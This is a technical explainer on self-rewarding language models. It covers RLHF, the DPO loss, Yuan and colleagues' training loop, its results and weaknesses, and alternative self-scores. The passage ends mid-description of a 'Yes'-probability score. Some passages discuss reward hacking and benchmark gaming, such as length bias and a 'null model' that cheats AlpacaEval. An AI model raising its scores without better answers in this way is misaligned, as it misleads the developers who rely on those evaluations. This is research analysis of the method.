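# Self-rewarding language models: training a model on its own judgements, and how this fails

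## What a self-rewarding language model is

A self-rewarding language model is a large language model that produces its own training signal. It writes several answers to a prompt and scores them, and its developers then train it to make the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. They repeat the process with the new model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the method under that name in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Most other ways of improving a chatbot's answers use judgements from people, or from a second model that has learned from people.

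### One prompt through one round

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty." The model writes four answers, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes. Each answer then goes back to the same model with the prompt and marking instructions, and the model writes a short assessment that ends in a mark out of five. If the marks are 5, 4, 4 and 2, a script labels the answer marked 5 "chosen" and the one marked 2 "rejected", and discards the other two. Once the developers have a few thousand such pairs from many prompts, they train the model to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones. The next round starts with the updated model.

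The model is called the *policy* when it writes answers. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever selects the actions. The *judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare answers, and here it is the same model. A *self-reward* is any score that a model gives its own answers and that developers then use to train it. The score can be a written mark or, as in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. A *preference pair* is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, and an *iteration* is one pass of generating, scoring and training. Papers number the successive models M1, M2, M3 and so on.

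### Supervised fine-tuning, reward models and human feedback

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which often doesn't answer a user's question. The usual first fix is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them through training that raises the probability it assigns to those answers. This requires a written answer for every prompt. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one, so a second stage of training normally uses comparisons.

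The standard form of that second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the policy answered 31,000 further prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy towards higher scores. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter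 GPT-3.

To get numbers out of comparisons, a reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reinforcement learning step then trains the policy to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of text on which the reward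 model is no longer accurate, or produce only a single high-scoring answer.

### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

Most self-rewarding loops skip the separate reward model and train with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the penalised objective just described. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises it is

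$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

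The last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the preference probability, and taking the negative logarithm, yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

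In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$; $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model; $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser); $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs; and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The log-ratio times $\beta$ is the *implicit reward*. It is positive if training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if less likely. Because the constant that depends only on the prompt has cancelled out, implicit rewards can rank two answers to the same prompt but cannot compare answers to different prompts.

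For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer (about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model) and −3 for the rejected one (about a twentieth as likely). The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5, so the preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ and the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. At the start of training the loss was 0.69, because the policy and reference were the same model and both log-ratios were zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than before training.

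Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, weights each pair by $\sigma$ of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen answer's. In the case above, that weight is 0.38. If the labels are wrongly swapped, so that the answer with the higher implicit reward is labelled "rejected", the margin becomes −0.5, the loss rises to 0.97 and the weight rises to 0.62. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders against the label, whether the label is mistaken or the example is hard.

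### How one model came to hold both roles

Language models were used to supply preferences before DPO. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model two answers to a prompt designed to draw out harmful text and asked it, as a multiple-choice question, which was better according to a principle from a short written list. They trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on these choices and human labels for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning against that fixed model. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned from human labels of harm. Bai and colleagues wanted to "scale supervision", meaning to use less human oversight but of higher quality. Their case for this depended on the supervisor's abilities growing in proportion to those of the model it supervises, and on the supervisor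 staying aligned with what people intend. They also warned that automation might obscure how decisions are made.

Iterative DPO arrived a year later, almost as a by-product. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, were testing a loss function of their own and applied the same repeated scheme to DPO for comparison. They trained on human preferences, let the improved model write four answers to each of a set of new prompts, had a fixed outside reward model score them, paired the best with the worst and trained again on the old and new pairs together. The second round raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction following, from 50.2% to 53.6%. (Their own loss reached 54.7%.)

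Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used no scorer. In their method, SPIN, the chosen answer is always the human-written one from the fine-tuning data, and the rejected answer is whatever the previous model wrote for the same prompt. With the logistic loss they used, the objective has the form of DPO, with the previous model as the reference. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, they raised the average score on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. This matches their theory, in which training stops once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones. They acknowledge that a fixed body of human answers limits how well the model can perform.

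In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues kept the iterative DPO scheme but replaced the outside reward model with the policy itself. They argued that human preference data may limit what a model can learn, because the data can be no better than the people who produced it, and that a reward model frozen after training cannot improve along with the policy. They also argued that judging an answer against written criteria is a form of instruction following, so a model that learns to follow instructions better might also learn to judge better, and would then produce better training data for the next model.

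Neither reason is conclusive. The first is a conjecture about models beyond human level. The paper's experiments improved a 70-billion-parameter model over three iterations, but they started from human-written examples and did not approach that level. The second reason holds within a single training run, but RLHF does not require the reward model to stay frozen permanently. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new comparisons on the latest policy and train a new reward model from them, although most of their own comparisons came from the earlier supervised models. Self-reward removes the human labour each such update requires, but it also removes the human correction.

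### Errors of judgement as training data

If the judge marks the worse of two answers as chosen, DPO makes the next model more likely to write answers like it. That model also judges the next round, so the same update may shift its standards too. A separate, fixed judge can be just as wrong in the first round, but its standards do not change as the policy is trained. The main worry about self-rewarding is that a model's errors of judgement become its training data, and that each round adds to them.

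Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated the two effects while training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers. They flipped some of the model's correct judgements until it agreed with GPT-5, their outside referee, 72.1% of the time. Two runs shared the same first update, after which one continued with the model as its own judge and the other with a frozen judge. By the third iteration, answer quality as rated by GPT-5 had fallen a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. When initial agreement was 17%, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Most of the damage after the first update here therefore came from letting the judge change along with the policy. These were artificial errors in one model on one task, so the experiment is little evidence of how often this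 happens in ordinary runs.

A common way to track such errors is *label accuracy*, the share of preference pairs whose order agrees with a trusted outside judgement. Correcting them requires an *anchor*, a source of truth outside the model, such as human labels or answers that a program can check. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much people still contribute. The ranking runs from human judgements of every answer, through reusable evaluators that apply human criteria, to rewards that involve no human evaluation. A self-rewarding model with a human-written marking scheme falls between the last two. According to the survey, feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. A model that is both policy and judge is clearly at risk, because a false belief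 that leads it to write a wrong answer can also lead it to approve one.

### Win rates and AlpacaEval

It is hard to measure whether a loop has improved a model, because most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Researchers therefore report *win rates*, or how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed opponent, usually as judged by another language model. The most common test in this literature is AlpacaEval. In the version described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the tested model and its opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads each pair of answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so 50% means parity. AlpacaEval's maintainers say a run costs under $10 and takes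 under three minutes. The first version of AlpacaEval, like the AlpacaFarm results above, used a weaker OpenAI model, Davinci003, as the opponent, so those win rates are not comparable with win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge is also biased towards long answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues prompted it to be concise and 64.3% when they prompted it to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length between the two answers, and how hard the instruction is for the opponent. Setting the length term to zero gives the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the opponent's. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged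 only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two prompts. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, but the comparison covered only 38 models and the difference had a p-value of 0.07.

The length correction could work poorly for self-rewarding models. Its regression needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate the effect of length, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a self-rewarding loop makes nearly all of a model's answers long, the estimate could be poor. Controlling for length also does not stop a model from getting high scores in other ways. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant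 text to every instruction. That was a deliberate attack, but a self-rewarding loop also selects for text that a language model scores highly, and a second language model may score the same text highly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that their own evaluation might need deeper analysis because it used a language model both to supply the reward and to grade the outcome.

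## The original training loop, step by step

Yuan and colleagues trained a sequence of models, starting from M0, which is Meta's pretrained language model Llama 2 70B. M1 is M0 after supervised fine-tuning on two small sets of human data. M2 is M1 after DPO on preference pairs that M1 wrote and scored, and M3 is M2 after DPO on pairs that M2 wrote and scored. They counted M1, M2 and M3 as three iterations, but training M1 involved no self-reward, so their main results come from two rounds of the loop. The version they published at ICML in July 2024 adds one result from a further round.

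A later survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes the method as the first widely noted example of a truly recursive training loop, because the reward signal improves along with the policy. It is hard to tell from the results how much the reward signal improved.

### The human data

Both sets of human data come from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote prompts and answers and ranked the answers to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 English examples to teach the model to follow instructions. Each example paired the opening prompt of a conversation with an answer that people had ranked best. They also fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 70B on these examples alone, as a baseline.

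The other set teaches the model to judge. Each example contains marking instructions, a prompt and an answer, followed by the assessment the model should learn to write, which consists of a short justification and a mark out of five. Open Assistant has rankings but no such assessments, so the researchers had the baseline model write them for the human answers. They kept its assessments only where the marks put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Because the baseline gave so many 4s, they also threw out some of the examples with that mark. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing, none of which overlap with the 3,200 instruction examples.

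So people ranked the answers, and a model supplied the reasons and the marks. The filter can't detect a bad reason behind a correct ranking, and when a prompt has only two answers, arbitrary marks will often put them in the right order by luck. Later teams have varied this step. For example, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used a newer model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to mark a chosen and a rejected answer, and kept both assessments if the chosen answer scored higher.

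The conference version of Yuan and colleagues' paper includes one of their judging examples. A volunteer had answered the prompt "Who are you?" by saying, truthfully, that they were an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant. The target assessment gives this answer one point out of five, for relevance. The answer does not get the other four points, one of them because the volunteer does not write as an AI assistant would.

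### The marking instructions

The marking scheme is additive: the judge starts from zero and gives a point for each of five criteria. An answer earns

- one point if it is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete;
- another if it deals with a substantial part of the question;
- a third if it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way;
- a fourth if it clearly comes from an AI assistant's perspective and is direct, comprehensive and well organised;
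- a fifth if it fits the question perfectly, contains nothing extraneous and reflects expert knowledge.

Under the instructions, the judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the mark. The instructions also include using web search "as necessary", a phrase left over from an earlier prompt, though Llama 2 could not search the web. Yuan and colleagues chose this wording after trying others. Judgements made with one alternative five-point scale agreed with people's far less often.

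None of the five criteria directly covers correctness. An answer can be relevant, complete and well organised but still wrong, though a judge may well treat accuracy as part of "expert knowledge".

### From a prompt to a preference pair

The loop needs prompts that the model has not trained on. Yuan and colleagues generated them with Llama 2-Chat 70B, a chatbot that Meta had built from the same pretrained model. For each new prompt, they gave it eight examples, six from the human data and two that it had generated earlier, and had it write another in the same style. They then filtered out prompts that were too similar to existing ones, contained certain keywords or fell outside length limits. The first round used about 5,000 prompts and the second about 15,000 new ones.

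Using a fixed model for this step was a convenience. In a small check, M1, M2 and M3 all wrote new prompts in 30 out of 30 attempts, although M2 and M3 tended to write several and then start answering them.

The current model writes four answers to each prompt, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.9 limits each choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The same model then scores the answers under the same settings. Because the scores are also sampled, they can vary between attempts, so Yuan and colleagues had the model score every answer three times and took the mean.

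Suppose that the four answers to a prompt receive these marks:

| Answer | Marks | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | chosen |
| B | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | unused |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | unused |
| D | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | rejected |

The pair is A over D. Writing $r_{k,j}$ for the $j$-th mark of answer $y_k$, the rule is

$$\bar r_k = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} r_{k,j}, \qquad y_w = y_{\arg\max_k \bar r_k}, \qquad y_l = y_{\arg\min_k \bar r_k}$$

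and a script drops the prompt if the highest and lowest means are equal, which happens only when all four answers tie.

Averaging helps to separate answers. On the first marks alone, A and C would tie for top with 4 each, and on the last marks alone, B and D would tie for bottom. But A's lead over C depends on a single mark. If A's last mark had been 3 instead of 5, its mean would have been 3.67 and C would have been chosen. D would have come last either way, so the label "rejected" is more secure here than "chosen".

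DPO also does not use how far apart the means are. A and D differ by 1.67 points, but a pair of best and worst answers that differed by a third of a point, the smallest possible difference, would count just as much in training.

The two answers in a pair can be very similar. In an example from Yuan and colleagues' paper, the prompt is a request for tips on taking better photographs with a smartphone. Both answers list the same eight tips, from cleaning the lens to editing the result, in nearly the same order and often in the same words. The most visible difference is that the chosen answer ends with a short paragraph recommending practice, which doesn't clearly make the answer more useful.

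The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Each prompt yields at most one pair, so if all the prompts went through the whole procedure, the yield fell from about 79% to about 46%. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the fall. M2 may have given all four answers the same mean mark more often than M1 did, or more often failed to state a mark in the required form. The yield matters when budgeting a run, because 15,000 prompts require 60,000 answers and 180,000 assessments, and here they produced fewer than 7,000 pairs.

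### Training settings

Yuan and colleagues started supervised fine-tuning with a learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter update) of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ and lowered it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ along a cosine curve. They computed the loss only on the target answer's tokens, not the prompt's. For DPO, they lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ and set β to 0.1. Both stages used batches of 16 examples and a dropout rate of 0.1, so training switched off a random tenth of the network's activations at each step to reduce overfitting.

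To decide when to stop training, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare each copy's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous copy's. At 16 pairs a step, one pass through the first round's pairs takes about 248 steps, so they had few copies to choose from. Still, Claude 2 served as an outside judge, and it might have caught the problem if the self-reward had started to push the model in a bad direction during a round. Repeating the recipe without such an outside check is therefore riskier.

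The prompts also came from outside the loop, from Llama 2-Chat, which had been trained on more than a million human annotations. Llama 2-Chat supplied no answers or scores, but its prompts determined which kinds of request the loop used for training.

### Changes in the answers

Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' answers to 256 test prompts. They gave it each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie if its two judgements disagreed. M1 beat the baseline on 30.5% of the prompts and lost on 30.9%, so learning to judge had not made the model noticeably worse at answering. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% and lost on 11.7%. M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%, and it beat the baseline on 62.5% and lost on 9.8%.

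The table gives results on other tests. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. The last four rows are standard benchmarks with known answers: ARC-Easy (school science questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), Natural Questions (factual questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects).

| Test | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | – | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
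| MT-Bench, overall | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.30 | 3.50 |
| MT-Bench, reasoning | 5.30 | 4.35 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 76.49 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 |
| GSM8K (%) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (%) | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo doubled from M1 to M3. At the time, M3 ranked above Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%). Llama 2-Chat 70B is a more informative comparison because it started from the same pretrained model. It scored 13.87%, between M1 and M2. These win rates are not corrected for length, though, and the average answer grew from 1,092 characters with M1 to 2,552 with M3.

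The extra round in the conference version raised the win rate to 22.97%. The successive gains were therefore 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 percentage points, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the improvement would probably stop.

The gains were uneven across subjects. On AlpacaEval, most categories of instruction improved, but mathematics and logical reasoning did not. On MT-Bench, the combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose by 0.34 points from M1 to M3, against 0.55 for the other categories. On reasoning alone, M3 was still half a point below the baseline, because adding the judging data had lowered M1's score by almost a full point and the loop recovered only about half of that.

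Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations: that Open Assistant contains few reasoning prompts, so the model had little practice with them, and that the loop mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. A third possibility is that the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones in subjects where the policy itself makes mistakes. The results don't distinguish between these. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the same weakness in mathematics with a version of the loop in which the model judges individual steps of a solution.

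From M1 to M3, the stage in which the loop was at work, the model's answers improved in GPT-4's judgement, but its scores fell on seven of the nine standard benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues ran, all of which have fixed answers. Most of the falls were between two and four points, and the largest, on ARC-Easy, was almost six. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, which is fair compared with the original Llama 2, since M3 still beat it on GSM8K and Natural Questions. They point out that several of the benchmarks test which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability, which is quite different from what the loop trains. They also note that OpenAI saw similar losses when it trained InstructGPT with human feedback, so the losses need not be a consequence of self-reward itself.

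### Changes in the judge

Yuan and colleagues tested each model as a judge by having it score the 541 held-out examples and comparing its scores with the human rankings. The examples cover about 190 instructions, with an average of 2.85 answers each.

| Agreement with human rankings | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order (%) | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Whole ranking identical (%) | 10.1 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
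| Answers marked 5 that people ranked first (%) | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

The first row shows what later papers call label accuracy. It rose 13.6 points, from 65.1% for the baseline to 78.7% for M1. Their training differed only in the judging examples added for M1, so this gain comes from human rankings. The two rounds of self-reward then raised it by 3.0 points, to 81.7%. The test set has a little over 500 pairs, so 3 points is about 15 pairs, and the figures have no error bars.

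Measured by the correlations, however, the loop improved the judge more than the judging examples had. Both correlations measure how well two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's, the simpler one, equals the share of pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely, if there are no ties. It rose by only 0.020 when the judging examples were added and by 0.071 over the two rounds of the loop. Spearman's shows the same pattern.

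The measures are also hard to reconcile. If M1 never gave two answers the same mark, agreement on 78.7% of pairs would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.57, more than twice the reported 0.253. The most likely reason is ties, which are common with marks out of five and which the paper's definition of pairwise agreement does not cover. If so, the percentage could change because a model gives tied marks more or less often, even if it is no better or worse at telling good answers from bad. The safest conclusion is that the judge improved with the seed examples and did not get worse over two rounds of the loop. How much of the total improvement came from the seed examples and how much from the loop depends on the measure.

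The judge improved during the loop even though DPO trained M2 and M3 only on ordinary prompts and answers, which don't resemble marking exercises. This fits Yuan and colleagues' idea that judging is a form of instruction following, though they did not test this separately. The reported improvement over two rounds is small, and the share of top marks that went to people's favourite answers fell slightly from M2 to M3.

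### Two ablations

In an ablation, Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples to find out what they contributed, and ran the loop from the baseline model. The model often failed to give a mark in the required form, and when it did give one, the marks tended towards 4. From the same number of prompts, the loop produced 541 pairs in the first round, roughly a seventh of the usual number, and 429 in the second, roughly a sixteenth. The resulting models improved on the baseline but performed much worse than M2 and M3.

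The loop can therefore run without judging examples, though badly. The experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from worse labels and how much from having so few. To find out, one would need to train M1 on a random 541 of its own pairs and compare the results.

The other ablation replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues collected 11,254 answers to which the model had given a perfect 5, added them to the human examples and repeated the fine-tuning. They also tuned the weight of the new examples. The resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, and they found no configuration that did better.

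This negative result is useful because imitating one's own best answers is the simplest form of self-training. Part of the explanation may be that a perfect mark is weak evidence that an answer is the best one. People had ranked first only 41.5% of the held-out answers to which M1 gave a 5. With fewer than three answers per instruction on average, picking at random would find the favourite at least 35% of the time. Comparing the best and worst of four answers to the same prompt is easier for the judge, because its marks can be too generous throughout and still put the two in the right order. The model also has less to learn from imitation, since it already produces these answers with fair probability, whereas a rejected answer gives it an example to move away from. Yuan and colleagues did not investigate which of these matters more, and their result covers one model and one threshold.

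### Strength of the evidence

The study used one base model and, as far as the reported results show, one training run of each kind, so it can't show how much the results vary with the random seed. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) provided a partial replication within months. It includes a run of the self-rewarding loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is about a ninth the size of Llama 2 70B and which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers sampled seven answers per prompt and eleven marks per answer, and changed the selection rule to favour shorter answers. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.47% before the first round, 34.87% after the third and 35.49% after the fourth. The improvement is therefore not limited to Llama 2 70B, and here too it had nearly stopped by the last round. The replication is not fully independent, because it reused the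 original prompts and judging examples, and some of its researchers worked at Meta and New York University, as in the original study.

In the original study by Yuan and colleagues, almost all the evidence about answer quality comes from GPT-4, which may favor the same answers as the judge in the loop. The main safeguard is a human comparison on 50 test prompts, in which three of the authors voted on each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which. M3 beat the baseline on 66% of the prompts and lost on 18%, while M2 won on 56% and lost on 20%.

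Fifty prompts are enough to detect a difference of that size. Leaving out ties, M3 won 33 comparisons and lost 9, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two models were equally good. The authors' votes therefore support the claim that the loop improved on the baseline. They are less useful for judging M3 against M2, because the authors did not compare the two directly. The votes also differ from GPT-4's on M1. GPT-4 had found M1 level with the baseline, but in the authors' votes it won 28% of comparisons and lost 46%. With so few prompts, two equally good models would produce a split like that about one time in five, so the difference may be due to chance. Authors who judge their own method can also recognise its style, even in a blind comparison, especially when later models write longer answers.

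The argument for self-reward is that a judge updated with the policy will do better than a fixed one, but Yuan and colleagues report no run that kept M1 as the judge for the second round. This is a more basic gap in the design, because M3's lead over M2 could have several sources. The second round started from a better policy, used three times as many prompts and trained on 75% more pairs, and any of these could help even with an unchanged judge.

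Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They wanted to know how the effect depends on the number of iterations and the starting model's ability. They did not know whether, or under what circumstances, the model would engage in reward hacking, which means raising its score without giving better answers. They thought the growth in answer length needed closer study. They suggested using seed prompts from a wider range of sources to help with reasoning, and replacing generated prompts with ones from real users.

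They also did no safety evaluation. They wrote that, in the best case, a judge that improves from round to round could catch unsafe answers that earlier versions missed. The experiment provides no evidence for or against this, and none of the five marking criteria mentions harm.

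## Choosing how the model scores its own answers

In the original loop, the model writes a short assessment of each answer and ends it with a mark out of five. DPO needs only a chosen and a rejected answer, so any way of ranking a model's answers to one prompt can replace the written marks. Researchers have tried scoring answers directly from the model's probabilities and, for mathematics, comparing single steps of a solution. Log-probability, entropy and majority votes can also serve as scores, but they raise separate questions about collapse. Written marks worked with a 70-billion-parameter model, but in several experiments from 2024 and 2025 they did little for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the alternatives usually did better.

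### Written marks from a prompted judge

A prompted judge needs a marking scheme and a model that can apply it. It is also slow; the original loop required twelve written assessments per prompt. But developers can read the judge's reasons and change its criteria, which is useful for open-ended requests where quality has several aspects.

The wording of the marking scheme strongly affects how often the model agrees with people. Yuan and colleagues tried two five-point schemes on their baseline model, which had not trained on judging examples. With the additive scheme of the original loop, the model put 65.1% of pairs of answers in the same order as people did. The figure was only 26.6% when the model instead picked which of five descriptions, from "incomplete" to "perfect", best fit each answer.

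Ties may explain part of that gap but not all of it, because the Spearman correlation with human rankings was 0.25 for the additive scheme and −0.18 for the other. Under the other scheme, answers that people ranked lower tended to get higher marks, so training on those marks would probably have moved the model towards answers people like less. Yuan and colleagues think the additive scheme works better because it splits the judgement into smaller questions, though they did not test this separately. The result is a good reason to try a marking scheme on a few hundred human-ranked answers before the first round.

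Marks out of five also produce many ties. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, gave a five-point prompt to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The models gave the better answer a higher mark only 17% to 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results overstate the problem for training because the models often gave both answers the same mark. The test counts a tie as a failure, but in a training loop a tie only leaves one fewer pair to train on.

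*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports results on RewardBench with ties left out. Mistral-7B gave the better answer the higher mark about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and Mistral-7B-Instruct did so about 60% of the time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also a small model, did better in the meta-rewarding study, though that run used many more marks per answer.

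### The implicit reward

A model trained with DPO already provides another score, the implicit reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DICE, a method that uses this reward to rank the model's new answers. DICE computes the reward from the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the current model (the policy) to its probability under the model before its latest round of DPO (the reference).

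This method doesn't require the model to be good at judging or to write assessments, because the developers only run both models over each finished answer. They do need a model already trained with DPO on trusted preference data, and the model it started from. The score depends only on what the latest round of training changed, so in effect it extends that round's labels to new answers. Poor labels will therefore produce poor scores. Chen and colleagues warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

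The experiments with DICE started from Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama-3-8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In each round, the model wrote sixteen answers per prompt. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr and from 18.20% to 27.55% for Llama. When the models scored their answers with written marks instead, they reached only 14.14% and 21.80%.

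These figures do not compare the two scores on equal terms, because DICE also subtracts a penalty for length and mixes the original preference pairs into each round. Without either addition, the implicit reward took Zephyr to 13.32% in the first round, less than the 15.36% it reached with written marks. Adding only the length penalty raised this to 18.88%, and adding only the original pairs raised it to 15.92%. Most of DICE's advantage in that round therefore came from the length penalty.

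Chen and colleagues also tested the score more directly, by comparing it with GPT-4o's preferences on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs. A conventional reward model that they trained on the same preference data agreed on 62.4%, and another trained on 555,000 examples agreed on 65.6%. The implicit reward did best, but it still disagreed with GPT-4o on about three pairs in ten. Chen and colleagues also saw no continued improvement beyond three iterations.

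### The probability of "Yes"

Garg and colleagues' own method, Implicit Preference Optimization, also avoids written marks. (It is unrelated to the DPO variant that shares the abbreviation IPO.) They give the model a prompt, an answer and a question about the answer's quality, with instructions to reply only "Yes" or "No". They then read the probabilities of these two words as the model's first token and compute

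$$s(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

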